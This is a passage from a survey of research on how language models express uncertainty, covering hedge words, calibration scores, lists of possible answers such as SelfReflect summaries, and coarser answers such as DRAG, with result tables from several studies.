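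Answers given with the same hedge tended to be more accurate on datasets where the model was more accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.76. A model that used each hedge for a steady level of confidence would say "possibly" more often on hard questions and "almost certainly" more often on easy ones. These models adjusted their wording too little, so answers with the same hedge were wrong more often on the harder datasets.

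The order of the hedges was unstable too. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the order was always the same. Rare hedges can add noise, since the accuracy of a hedge that appears only ten times is uncertain by about 23 percentage points. But the average was still 0.21 when the researchers counted only hedges that appeared at least 100 times.

Another of their criticisms is less convincing. They wanted some hedges to have an accuracy near zero, but found a hedge with accuracy below 10% in only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right about half the time. If its "very doubtful" answers were right only 10% of the time, it should have given the opposite answers, which would have been right 90% of the time.

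### Marker internal confidence in newer models

In May 2026, Liu and Cohan published a larger study with 13 models: three versions of Gemini, three sizes of GPT-5, five of Qwen3 and two Llama models. They used 11 datasets, including PopQA, SimpleQA and several sets of science questions. They prompted each model for a short answer with at most one hedge per sentence. The researchers analysed hedges that appeared at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as another category.

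Their seven measures cover these questions:

- **Error within a task.** How well does a hedge's average confidence on some questions predict the confidence of new sentences from the same dataset? If "probably" averaged 0.6 and a new sentence with "probably" had a confidence of 0.9, the error would be 0.3.
- **Error across tasks.** How well does the average from one dataset predict confidence in another?
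- **Variation of each hedge.** How much does a hedge's average change between datasets, relative to its size?
- **Spread between hedges.** How far apart are the averages of different hedges in the same dataset?
- **Rank correlation.** Do the hedges come in the same order in different datasets?
- **Links with accuracy and with faithfulness.** Does a hedge's average rise on datasets where the model is more accurate, or where its cMFG is higher? The researchers calculate these two correlations separately.

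| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error within a task | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Error across tasks | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Variation of each hedge | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Spread between hedges | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Rank correlation | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation without unhedged sentences | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

GPT-5's error more than doubled when the averages came from a different dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error stayed low, but its hedges also had one of the smallest spreads, so they all stood for nearly the same confidence. If a model is about equally confident in everything, any hedge will predict its confidence well, so the low error does not mean that Gemini's hedges were more informative.

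The detailed results for Qwen3 32B show how much the meaning of a hedge can change. These are the average confidences for four hedges on four of the datasets:

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "Likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "Might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, "possibly" stood for more confidence than "probably" did on PopQA. A conversion table made from PopQA would therefore badly underestimate the model's confidence on SciQ.

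The prompt may have caused some of this shift. It told models to hedge their answers and did not limit the request to cases of doubt. For example, Qwen3 32B wrote, "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide", with an intrinsic confidence of 1.00. A model free to omit the hedge might have used "likely" only for harder questions. But the prompt did allow phrases such as "I am certain", so the model could have followed it without sounding unsure.

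The researchers' measure of confidence may also have narrowed the differences between hedges. Their judge checks whether the whole sentence, including the hedge, is consistent with each resampled answer. "It was possibly 1908" is arguably consistent with "It was possibly 1912", even though the model has changed its answer. Weakly hedged claims could therefore appear more stable than they are. The human labelers followed the same instructions as the judge, so their close agreement with it would not reveal this problem.

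### Graded hedges and the choice to hedge at all

Most of the models seemed to rank their hedges consistently until Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. The rank correlation then fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the median afterwards was 0.39. Qwen3 32B's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Qwen3 1.7B's barely changed, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

For most models, the difference between hedging and not hedging was steadier than the differences between hedges, so whether an answer has a hedge may be a more dependable signal than which hedge it has. It still needs checking for each model, because a high rank correlation shows only that unhedged sentences keep a similar position in the ranking, not that they have the highest confidence. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, while those with "most likely" averaged 0.81.

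The low correlations also make the hedges look more disordered than they are. "Probably" and "likely" mean nearly the same thing to people, and Qwen3 32B used them almost interchangeably. Swapping two near-synonyms in a ranking lowers the correlation but does little harm to a reader. The same model's average was higher for "probably" than for "possibly" on all 11 datasets. Liu and Cohan also found that larger models' averages tended to form several clusters, which suggests that these models distinguish a few broad levels of confidence. A conversion table with two or three levels might work better than one with a separate number for every phrase, though it would still have to allow for the difficulty of the questions.

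A prompt adapted from MetaFaith made the hedges less distinct. The spread between them shrank in all four models tested, and for Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This fits the possibility that MetaFaith raises cMFG partly by making hedges uniformly moderate, but it doesn't prove it.

### Hedges scored on a human scale

The two studies above let each model define its own scale. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* instead converts hedges into numbers with human ratings, then checks whether those numbers match the model's accuracy. The researchers built their set of rated sentences as follows:

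1. Four models (GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 200 SimpleQA questions with the correct answers. They expressed each answer in 50 ways, ten for each of five levels from high confidence to a refusal.
2. Online workers rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded. Each sentence received five ratings.
3. The researchers identified careful workers, who had followed the instruction to give refusals a score of 0. For each level, they kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of the careful workers' average.
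4. They kept the sentences that still had at least three ratings, and averaged those ratings.

The filter left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings and 1,622 sentences, 988 of them at the "moderate" level. It removed careless answers, but it must also have removed some honest disagreement about what a hedge means. The final scores therefore show more agreement than there probably is.

The researchers then trained a small language model to predict the ratings. On the 1,622 sentences, it was typically off by about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5 was typically off by about 17 points with the decisiveness instructions from Yona and colleagues, and by about 14 with a simple request for a score. The small model could score a full set of SimpleQA answers in about a second at almost no cost, while GPT-5 took over ten minutes and cost $3.12 with the longer instructions. The small model's advantage in accuracy may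 be smaller on ordinary replies, because its training sentences came from a similar process to the test sentences and passed through the same filter.

With this tool, the researchers compared a plain prompt with one that asked for hedges when the model was uncertain. They measured ECE and discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. These are some of the results on SimpleQA:

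| Model | Prompt | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Plain | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | Request to hedge | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | Request for a number | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Request to hedge | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Request for a number | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 235B | Plain | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 235B | Request to hedge | 0.19 | 0.70 |
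| Qwen3 235B | Request for a number | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Asking for hedges helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B a great deal but made almost no difference to GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5's hedges became more reliable when it reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, requested hedges were better calibrated than stated numbers for seven of the ten models.

The paper contrasts these results with the earlier finding by Yona and colleagues that models hedge poorly whatever the prompt. Both studies asked models to hedge in almost the same way, so better prompting doesn't explain the difference. The newer study used different models and compared hedges with accuracy, whereas the older one compared them with consistency. The newer results are also modest, with a best ECE of 0.19 in the table. Some of the discrimination may come from refusals, which the researchers counted as answers with zero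 confidence.

### Fine-tuning toward human ratings

The same researchers tried to train Qwen3 8B to hedge without being asked. They sampled ten of its answers to each of 200 questions, used the variation in meaning among those answers to assign each question one of the five confidence levels, and trained the model on 40 sentences per question at that level.

The results depended on the dataset. On Natural Questions, ECE under the plain prompt fell from 0.440 to 0.284 and discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, ECE fell only from 0.778 to 0.755, and asking the original model to hedge worked better, with an ECE of 0.715.

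A mismatch in the training examples may have limited the gains. The models that wrote the sentences had the correct answers, but the confidence levels came from Qwen's own attempts. If Qwen had been unsure between two wrong years, it would have learned to state the right year with little confidence. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning avoids this because it hedges the model's own answers.

### Inserting "possibly" and "certainly"

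Another way to test the meaning of a hedge is to put it into a statement and see how the model's probabilities change. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, did this with open models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their main test has 7,731 facts, each with one correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. For the bridge, the options could be:

- The bridge opened in 1908.
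- The bridge opened in 1912.
- The bridge opened in 1920.

The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each full sentence and rescale the results to add up to 1. The highest value is the model's confidence in its most probable answer. They then insert "possibly" or "certainly" into every option, or begin each one with a phrase such as "I'm 25% confident that", and repeat the calculation. Because all the options receive the same words, confidence changes only if the insertion affects some options more than others.

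The models were generally overconfident, and "possibly" reduced their calibration error more consistently than low percentages did. Without a comparison that inserts a neutral word, this is weak evidence that the models responded to "possibly" as an expression of doubt. "Certainly" also reduced the error in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B, by making them less confident. Any unusual word might have this effect if it made the sentences less familiar and brought their probabilities closer together.

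Kissling and colleagues suggest that larger models begin to match their confidence to such words. But Gemma 3 12B was the largest model they tested, and its results for "certainly" count against this.

### Choosing words for a known probability

A model could have a steady scale of hedges but fail to use it because it can't tell how confident it is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, from July 2026, helps to separate these abilities by giving models the probabilities. Nine models received 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction. They chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". If all the estimates were close to 8%, for example, the event would be unlikely but the estimate fairly certain.

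The researchers repeated each test ten times and scored how often a model chose the same phrase. Their second score, for what they call calibration, mainly measures whether stronger phrases go with higher values. They compared pairs of cases in which the model had chosen different phrases and counted how often the stronger phrase went with the higher value. Models lost points for leaving some phrases unused.

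| Model | Order of likelihood phrases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 |

GPT-5.4 always made the same choice when it saw the same case again, and its likelihood phrases closely matched published probability ranges, with an average error of 0.08. But its order score for uncertainty phrases was only 0.37, and no other model scored above 0.40. Giving the models a summary of the estimates did not help, so arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle.

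The low uncertainty scores partly result from the test's design. The researchers chose parameters that produce fairly narrow sets of estimates, with standard deviations of at most about 7 percentage points. A model lost points if it never used the phrase "completely uncertain", even though that would be a strange way to describe an estimate of 45%, give or take 7 points. When the researchers instead measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

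The likelihood result is more informative because it shows that at least one recent model can apply a steady verbal scale when given the probability. Its hedges could still be unsteady in ordinary answers, where it would have to judge its own confidence first. The reinforcement learning method that trains a model to state a number and leaves the wording to a second model is well suited to this split between judging confidence and expressing it.

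### Lists and combined forms

None of these experiments measured whether a list of alternatives stands for a steady level of confidence. Liu, Zong and colleagues required each answer to be a single letter or a yes or no, which ruled out "A or C". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, the rated sentences all had to convey the same answer or refuse to give one, and under the grading rules a reply that offers several alternatives is incorrect. In the risk study, models could only pick phrases from a fixed set.

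Liu and Cohan allowed free text, but their analysis leaves out combinations of two hedges and would probably count plain lists and less precise answers as unhedged. Lists and less precise answers are harder to contradict than a single year, so a model that gave them whenever it was unsure would raise the average confidence of its unhedged sentences, and the analysis would not detect its uncertainty.

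## Experiments in which models list possible answers

A list of possible answers can tell a reader which answers the model would give if sampled repeatedly and, with a few hedges, roughly how often it would give each one. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), most of them at Apple, ran the main experiments on such lists in *SelfReflect*. They found that models seldom describe their own range of answers accurately when asked, but can do so after seeing a sample of those answers. Other researchers have trained models to give several answers with a probability for each.

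### Scoring a reply by what it predicts

Metrics such as cMFG split a reply into claims, so a list's score depends on how the judge splits it. Kirchhof and colleagues' metric, also called SelfReflect, avoids this step by treating the reply as a summary of all the answers the model might give. A good summary lets a reader predict the model's next answer as well as a large set of sampled answers would.

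In symbols, let A be the sampled answers, S the summary and B a fresh answer from the same model. The summary is ideal if:

p(B | S) = p(B | A)

Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences is impractical, so the metric works one word at a time:

1. Ask the model the same question 50 times and keep the answers as the reference set.
2. Sample 50 more answers to use as tests.
3. Hide one word of a test answer, skipping common words such as "the".
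4. Give a judge model the question, the summary and the rest of the test answer, and record the probability it assigns to every possible word.
5. Do the same with the reference set in place of the summary.
6. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

The final score is the average distance over all hidden words, test answers and questions:

score = average of W( p(word | question, summary, rest of answer), p(word | question, samples, rest of answer) )

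W is the 1-Wasserstein distance, here half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Lower scores are better, and 0 means that the summary and the samples lead to identical predictions.

The researchers prove that, if every probability is above zero, the judge's predictions match for every hidden word if and only if its probabilities for whole answers match. Suppose the predictions match for every hidden word. Changing one word of an answer then multiplies its probability by the same factor, whether the judge has the summary or the samples. Since a series of these changes can turn any answer into any other, the two sets of probabilities for whole answers are proportional. Both sets add up to 1, so they are equal.

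In the bridge example, suppose the hidden word is the year and the judge reads each summary in the most natural way.

| What the judge sees | 1908 | 1912 | 1920 | Other years | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twenty samples | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| "1908" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| "1908 or 1912" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "Most likely 1908, possibly 1912" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
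| "60% 1908, 30% 1912, 10% 1920" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| "Early in the twentieth century" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last row's score is based on the assumption that the judge guesses each year from 1901 to 1920 equally often. The coarser answer has the worst score in the table, although all twenty samples agree with it and its faithfulness under Yona and colleagues' formula is 1.00. A reply scores better on SelfReflect if it shows which specific answers the model would give, and a coarser answer doesn't show them.

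Real scores fall in a much narrower range because most of the hidden words are not the answer and the researchers flatten the judge's probabilities to give synonyms some weight. They multiply the scores by 1,000 for readability, which puts most of them between 80 and 130.

The paper's worked example uses seven sampled answers to the question of who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Four name Wilhelm Röntgen, two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one names Henri Becquerel.

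| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen only | 102 |
| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Becquerel | 84 |
| The same, adding that Röntgen discovered X-rays | 78 |
| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Röntgen | 92 |

Naming the other candidates improved the score even when the summary put the wrong one first. The detail about X-rays also improved it, because some of the samples mention X-rays. Extra detail can therefore improve a SelfReflect score, as can a better account of the alternatives.

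### Tests of the metric

The researchers checked the metric on summaries whose quality they already knew. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, 50 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote pairs of summaries, one better than the other. The table shows how often the better summary got the better score, where guessing would give 50%.

| Better summary | Worse summary | All | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
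|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Key facts changed | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Complete | Some options or details missing | 93.2% | 98.7% | 87.9% | 91.6% |
| "Most likely A, could also be B" | "A" | 85.3% | 95.0% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| "Most likely A, could also be B" | "Either A or B" | 72.8% | 74.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| A and B with percentages | "Either A or B" | 80.1% | 83.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

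The last three rows matter most for comparing ways to express uncertainty, but they are based on far fewer questions than the first two. The percentages are consistent with a total of 191 questions, with 121 from Natural Questions and only 19 from SimpleQA. The 95.0% for Natural Questions is therefore the most reliable of the dataset figures in the third row, but the metric did worse on the other datasets.

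An ordinary judge model did much worse on these comparisons. When asked to rate from 0 to 10 how well each summary matched the samples, it rated "Most likely A, could also be B" higher than "A" in only 19% of cases. Researchers who rely on a judge model's ratings may therefore undervalue lists of possible answers.

SelfReflect also relies on a judge model, and the choice of judge matters more than the paper suggests. Kirchhof and colleagues call the metric very robust to this choice, which is true for comparisons with bad summaries but less so for comparisons between "Most likely A, could also be B" and "Either A or B". On Natural Questions, the first kind of summary won 74% of the time with Qwen2.5 7B as the judge and 75% with the 72-billion-parameter version, but 60% with Phi 4 and 48% with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers looked closely at such comparisons when they chose Qwen as their judge,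 so their main figures may slightly overstate how well the metric performs.

The researchers also compared SelfReflect with human choices. For each pair of summaries, five raters saw a TriviaQA question and ten answers from Phi 4, and chose the summary that better summarised the answers. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. SelfReflect's agreement with the majority choice was 0.690, compared with 0.517 for the best metric from earlier work. Agreement between individual raters was 0.723.

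The two figures are not quite comparable, because the majority view of five people varies less than one person's opinion. The task also measures only how well a reply fits the samples. The raters could see all ten answers, so they did not have to decide which reply they would prefer if they had asked the question themselves.

### Lists with and without hedges

An answer such as "Most likely A, could also be B" expresses uncertainty implicitly by listing alternatives and explicitly by ranking them with hedges. This format beat both the single answer and the plain list, which is good evidence that the two forms of expression carry different information. Percentages seem to add a little more, since they beat the plain list more often than the verbal ranking did.

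The tests do not show how much each part contributes, because they never compare a plain list with a single answer. The distance formula gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a model gives only two answers, and the more common one has a share of p. If the judge reads "A or B" as even odds and p is at least one half, the distances are:

- **"A":** 1 − p
- **"A or B":** p − 0.5

The two are equal when p is 0.75. The list is the better summary when p is lower, and the single answer is better when p is higher. For a model that answers 1908 nineteen times out of twenty and 1912 once, "1908 or 1912" has a distance of 0.45, while "1908" has a distance of 0.05. A hedge that marks 1912 as unlikely would remove most of the list's error. Ranking the alternatives therefore matters most when one answer is far more common than the others.

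The researchers' plain lists were partly ranked, because they put the most common answer first. A judge that gave more weight to the first option would have scored these lists higher, so hedged lists might have a larger advantage over plain lists in random order.

### Models asked to summarise their own answers

Kirchhof and colleagues next tested whether 20 models could write such summaries for themselves. All were open models from 2024 and 2025, with up to about 100 billion parameters. The researchers compared four kinds of reply:

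- **Plain answer.** The model's most probable reply to the question.
- **Direct summary.** The prompt asks for the main possible answers, with phrases such as "most likely" and "could also be". If there is only one clear answer, the model should give just that.
- **Reasoned summary.** The model first reasons about which answers are possible and how likely each one is, then writes the summary.
- **Sampled summary.** The researchers sample 10 or 20 answers from the model, put them in the prompt, and ask the same model to summarise them.

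The table gives average scores on the three datasets for some of the larger models. The second column shows how often all of a model's sampled answers agreed.

| Model | Samples agree | Plain | Direct | Reasoned | From 10 samples | From 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
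| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

Asking for a summary usually made the score worse. Among the 16 models without built-in reasoning, only three small ones did better with a reasoned summary than with a plain answer, and by just two points. The four reasoning models did no better. QwQ 32B's score, for example, worsened from 96 with a plain answer to 105 with a summary written after reasoning.

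Summaries of 20 samples beat the plain answer for every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored 96 both ways. The models in the table improved by four to eight points, which is more meaningful than it looks on a scale that starts at 0, because a short summary can't be expected to score near 0. For one set of questions, summaries of Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90 when people wrote them and 88 when the model did. The models could therefore describe their range of answers about as well as people could when given the samples.

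The plain answer is hard to beat because it is the best possible summary whenever all the samples agree. Gemma 3 27B's samples agreed on 71% of the questions, so every alternative it offered on those questions lowered its score. A model that lists alternatives has to give only one answer on such questions, as well as choose the right alternatives on the others.

### Lists that do not match the samples

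To find out what went wrong, the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each of Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summaries, and each set of samples, by whether it contained one answer or several.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| **Samples agree** | 18% | 36% |
| **Samples differ** | 7% | 39% |

These are shares of all the questions. When the samples agreed, the model still listed several answers two thirds of the time (36 out of 54). When they differed, it did so 85% of the time. Listing alternatives was therefore a weak sign that the model's answers varied. On SimpleQA, the hardest of the three datasets, it was no sign of this, because the model listed alternatives on about 90% of questions whether or not its samples agreed.

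The 36% figure may slightly overstate the problem. The classifier was told to count samples as agreeing even if one or two differed from the rest, so a few of the "extra" alternatives may have been answers the model gave in those one or two samples.

The printed examples show two kinds of failure. When asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, the model gave 1988 in all ten samples shown, but its summary added that it could have been as early as 1986. When asked when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, the model gave ten different dates between 1616 and 1886. Its summary offered two dates in 1679, neither of which was among the ten. Expressing doubt was appropriate, but the summary would have given readers the wrong candidate dates and far too narrow a range.

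Unlike a tool that only counts options, SelfReflect gives the Valdivia summary no credit for listing alternatives, because the dates in the summary do not help predict the model's next answer.

Summaries did at least include the correct answer more often than plain replies. A judge model found it in these shares of Qwen2.5 72B's replies on Natural Questions:

| Reply | Contains the correct answer |
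|---|---|
| Plain answer | 71.3% |
| Direct summary | 72.2% |
| Reasoned summary | 74.1% |
| Sampled summary | 76.0% |

Some improvement is inevitable because a reply can name several answers and this measure does not penalize wrong ones. The gain of 4.7 percentage points is also modest. When the plain answer was wrong, the sampled summary usually did not include the correct one either.

### The cost and length of lists

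A plain answer took 1.56 seconds on average, compared with 3.65 seconds for a summary from 10 samples and 4.50 seconds for a summary from 20. The second ten samples improved most models' scores by only about one point, so ten may be enough for ordinary use.

A more awkward problem is that the metric does not penalize length. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that pasting all 50 samples into the reply would probably score very well, although nobody would want to read it. They treat brevity as a separate quality and say researchers should always report the length of summaries and some examples alongside the score.

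Among the 16 models without built-in reasoning, plain answers averaged 105 characters, compared with 175 for summaries from 10 samples, 195 for direct summaries and 303 for reasoned summaries. Reasoned summaries were the longest but scored worst for most models, so length alone cannot explain why sampled summaries did well, though it could explain part of their lead over plain answers. In the Nobel Prize example, one added detail improved the score by six points, about as much as sampling did for many models.

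About half of the sampled summaries from Qwen2.5 72B on TriviaQA gave a single answer, and about 45% gave two or three. In the remaining 5%, the model's answers varied widely and the lists could become very long. When asked for the highest award in the Boys' Brigade, a youth organisation, the model named the Queen's Badge as most likely and then listed ten other awards. That may be an accurate summary of its samples, but a user would probably learn as much from "I think it's the Queen's Badge, but I'm very unsure."

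Lists also help less when a model is given good information. On HotpotQA, where each question came with background text from Wikipedia, sampled summaries scored only one to three points higher than plain answers.

### Training models to give several answers

Sampling would be unnecessary if a model could learn to write the same summaries directly. Kirchhof and colleagues tried to train Qwen3 8B to do this, using 10,000 sampled summaries. After 20 rounds of training on Natural Questions, its score (lower is better) fell from 93 to 87 on the questions it had trained on, but only from 94 to 93 on new ones, and it rose from 95 to 98 on TriviaQA. The model seems to have memorised particular summaries and the general style. A second method, which trained it to prefer summaries over plain answers, did not help either.

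Reinforcement learning has had more success, though with a different goal. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence score. They rewarded it for answers that were correct, whereas SelfReflect measures whether a reply matches what the model would say if asked again. For answers a₁ to a₃ with confidences q₁ to q₃, the main reward is:

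reward = number of correct answers − average of (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is 1 if answer aᵢ is correct and 0 if wrong. The first term encourages the model to include the right answer in the list. The second is a Brier score, which encourages accurate confidences. If the model gave 1908, 1912 and 1920 with confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bridge opened in 1908, it would receive a reward of 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.91. If the bridge opened in 1912, the reward would still be about 0.71, while a training method that rewards only a single answer would give the model no credit for naming 1912 second.

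The researchers compared this with a version of the model trained to give one answer and a confidence score. They sampled that version three times and, separately, asked it for three answers. One test was medical diagnosis from a short description of symptoms. The other used HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some or all of the passages needed to answer them.

| Method | Diagnosis: correct answers per set | Diagnosis: first answer correct | HotpotQA: correct answers per set | HotpotQA: first answer correct |
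|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer training, three samples | 0.65 | 55% | 0.22 | 17% |
| Single-answer training, asked for three answers | 0.49 | 32% | 0.23 | 17% |
| Multi-answer training | 0.77 | 43% | 0.27 | 19% |

For the model sampled three times, "first answer" means one of the three chosen at random.

The model trained to give multiple answers found more correct answers on both tests. It needed about a third as much text as three separate samples, because it did not have to repeat its reasoning. On diagnosis, however, its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. A doctor who wants several possibilities to investigate might accept that, but someone who reads only the first answer would be worse off.

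The diagnosis results are also imperfect evidence about uncertainty, because several diagnoses could count as correct for one patient, so a longer list is partly a fuller answer. This problem is even clearer in the paper's third test, where the model wrote three different programs for the same task and all three could be right. HotpotQA is a better test of alternatives in the sense used here because each question has one correct answer, and the gains there were smaller.

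The confidence scores worked well for diagnosis, where the expected calibration error of the first answer was 0.01. On HotpotQA it was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency for the three confidences to add up to 1. The correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far lower. In a diagnosis printed in the paper, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30, which leaves no probability for any other illness. The model also gave pneumonia and bronchitis the same confidence after describing bronchitis as less likely in its reasoning.

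### Leaving room for answers not on the list

One remedy is to make "None of the above" an option. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list all possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. For open-ended questions, they asked models to assign any leftover probability to "None of the above". In the bridge example, a model might give 1908 a probability of 0.5, 1912 0.3, and "None of the above" the remaining 0.2.

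They compared this with two simpler requests, one for a single answer with a confidence score and one for two guesses with a probability for each. The table shows the expected calibration error on open-ended questions.

| Model | One answer | Two guesses | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

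The full list gave the best calibration for all four models, and also on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed little. Removing "None of the above" raised the calibration error from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1, so the option mattered more for the weaker model.

Part of the benefit comes from arithmetic. If a model lists two answers at 70% and 40%, at least one number must be too high, and scaling them to add up to 1 lowers the model's stated confidence in both. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 assign probabilities freely, then rescaling the numbers to add up to 1. In three of four comparisons, the rescaled numbers were better calibrated than those from a model told to make them add up. But in all four, they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that weighing the alternatives against each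 other helps a model judge its own answers.

Models can still give unreliable confidences when asked for several guesses. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes later work by Wang and Stengel-Eskin in which the confidences of listed candidates often added up to more than 1 and the models remained overconfident. *Hearsay or Fact?* also notes that results for full probability lists vary by task.

Mathematics is the clearest exception. On olympiad problems, asking Qwen3-4B for a full list of possible answers instead of one answer lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its calibration error from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues suggest that working through a mathematical problem leads to one result and rarely produces plausible alternatives, unlike recalling the name of a singer's first album. Reinforcement learning removed the disadvantage, raising accuracy to 74.0% and lowering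 calibration error to 0.205.

All these calibration figures cover only the answer with the highest probability. They show that considering alternatives can improve the probability a model gives its main answer, but not whether the probabilities of the second and third answers are well calibrated. Puri and colleagues did score every answer, and on diagnosis the error across all three was 0.04, so at least one trained model could give sensible probabilities to its alternatives as well as its first choice.

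## Experiments in which models give less specific answers

A model that is unsure of a detail can leave it out. Ellinger and Groh illustrate this with a hypothetical model that gives a different birthday for Albert Einstein each time someone asks, but always one in 1879. The best reply is "1879", the most specific answer that its replies agree on. "Probably March 10, 1879" does not show whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, so the hedged date would also be wrong.

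The drawback is that a reader may not realise the model was unsure, because "1879" is a normal answer to the question. Less specific answers also don't score higher under cMFG, which removes the effect of higher confidence, so researchers have tested them with other scores. Models can learn to give less specific answers, but some of the measured benefit comes from refusing to answer, and stronger models have gained less in some tests.

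### Multi-granularity question answering

Standard tests often mark a correct but less specific answer wrong. If the stored answer to "Where is the Guildhall School of Music and Drama?" is the Barbican Centre, "London" gets no credit. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed grading each reply against a series of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. They had a language model write such a series for 12,452 existing questions. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the series runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England.

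A reply counts as accurate if it matches any answer in the series. It also gets a score for informativeness, which depends on the position i of the answer it matches:

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

The most specific answer scores 1, and λ sets how quickly the score falls for coarser ones. Wrong answers and refusals both score 0.

The same paper introduced a way to produce coarser answers, called Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG):

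1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Ask a model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing useful in common.

For example, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958 for Mark Bils's birth. All three were wrong, but DRAG would reduce them to "1958", which is correct.

The researchers tested DRAG on two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The medium version's most probable answers were wrong 50% of the time. DRAG and prompts that allowed refusals both cut this to between 35% and 37%. With a refusal prompt, the model declined about 20% of the questions and gave correct but less specific answers to about 5%. With DRAG, it declined 7% and gave correct but less specific answers to about 20%.

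DRAG's accuracy also held up on obscure subjects, which Yona and colleagues take as a sign that models know something about these subjects, but in less detail. Guessing could explain part of this result. As the paper acknowledges, a model can guess from a Russian-sounding name that someone was born in Russia, without knowing anything else about them.

### Coarser answers and lists

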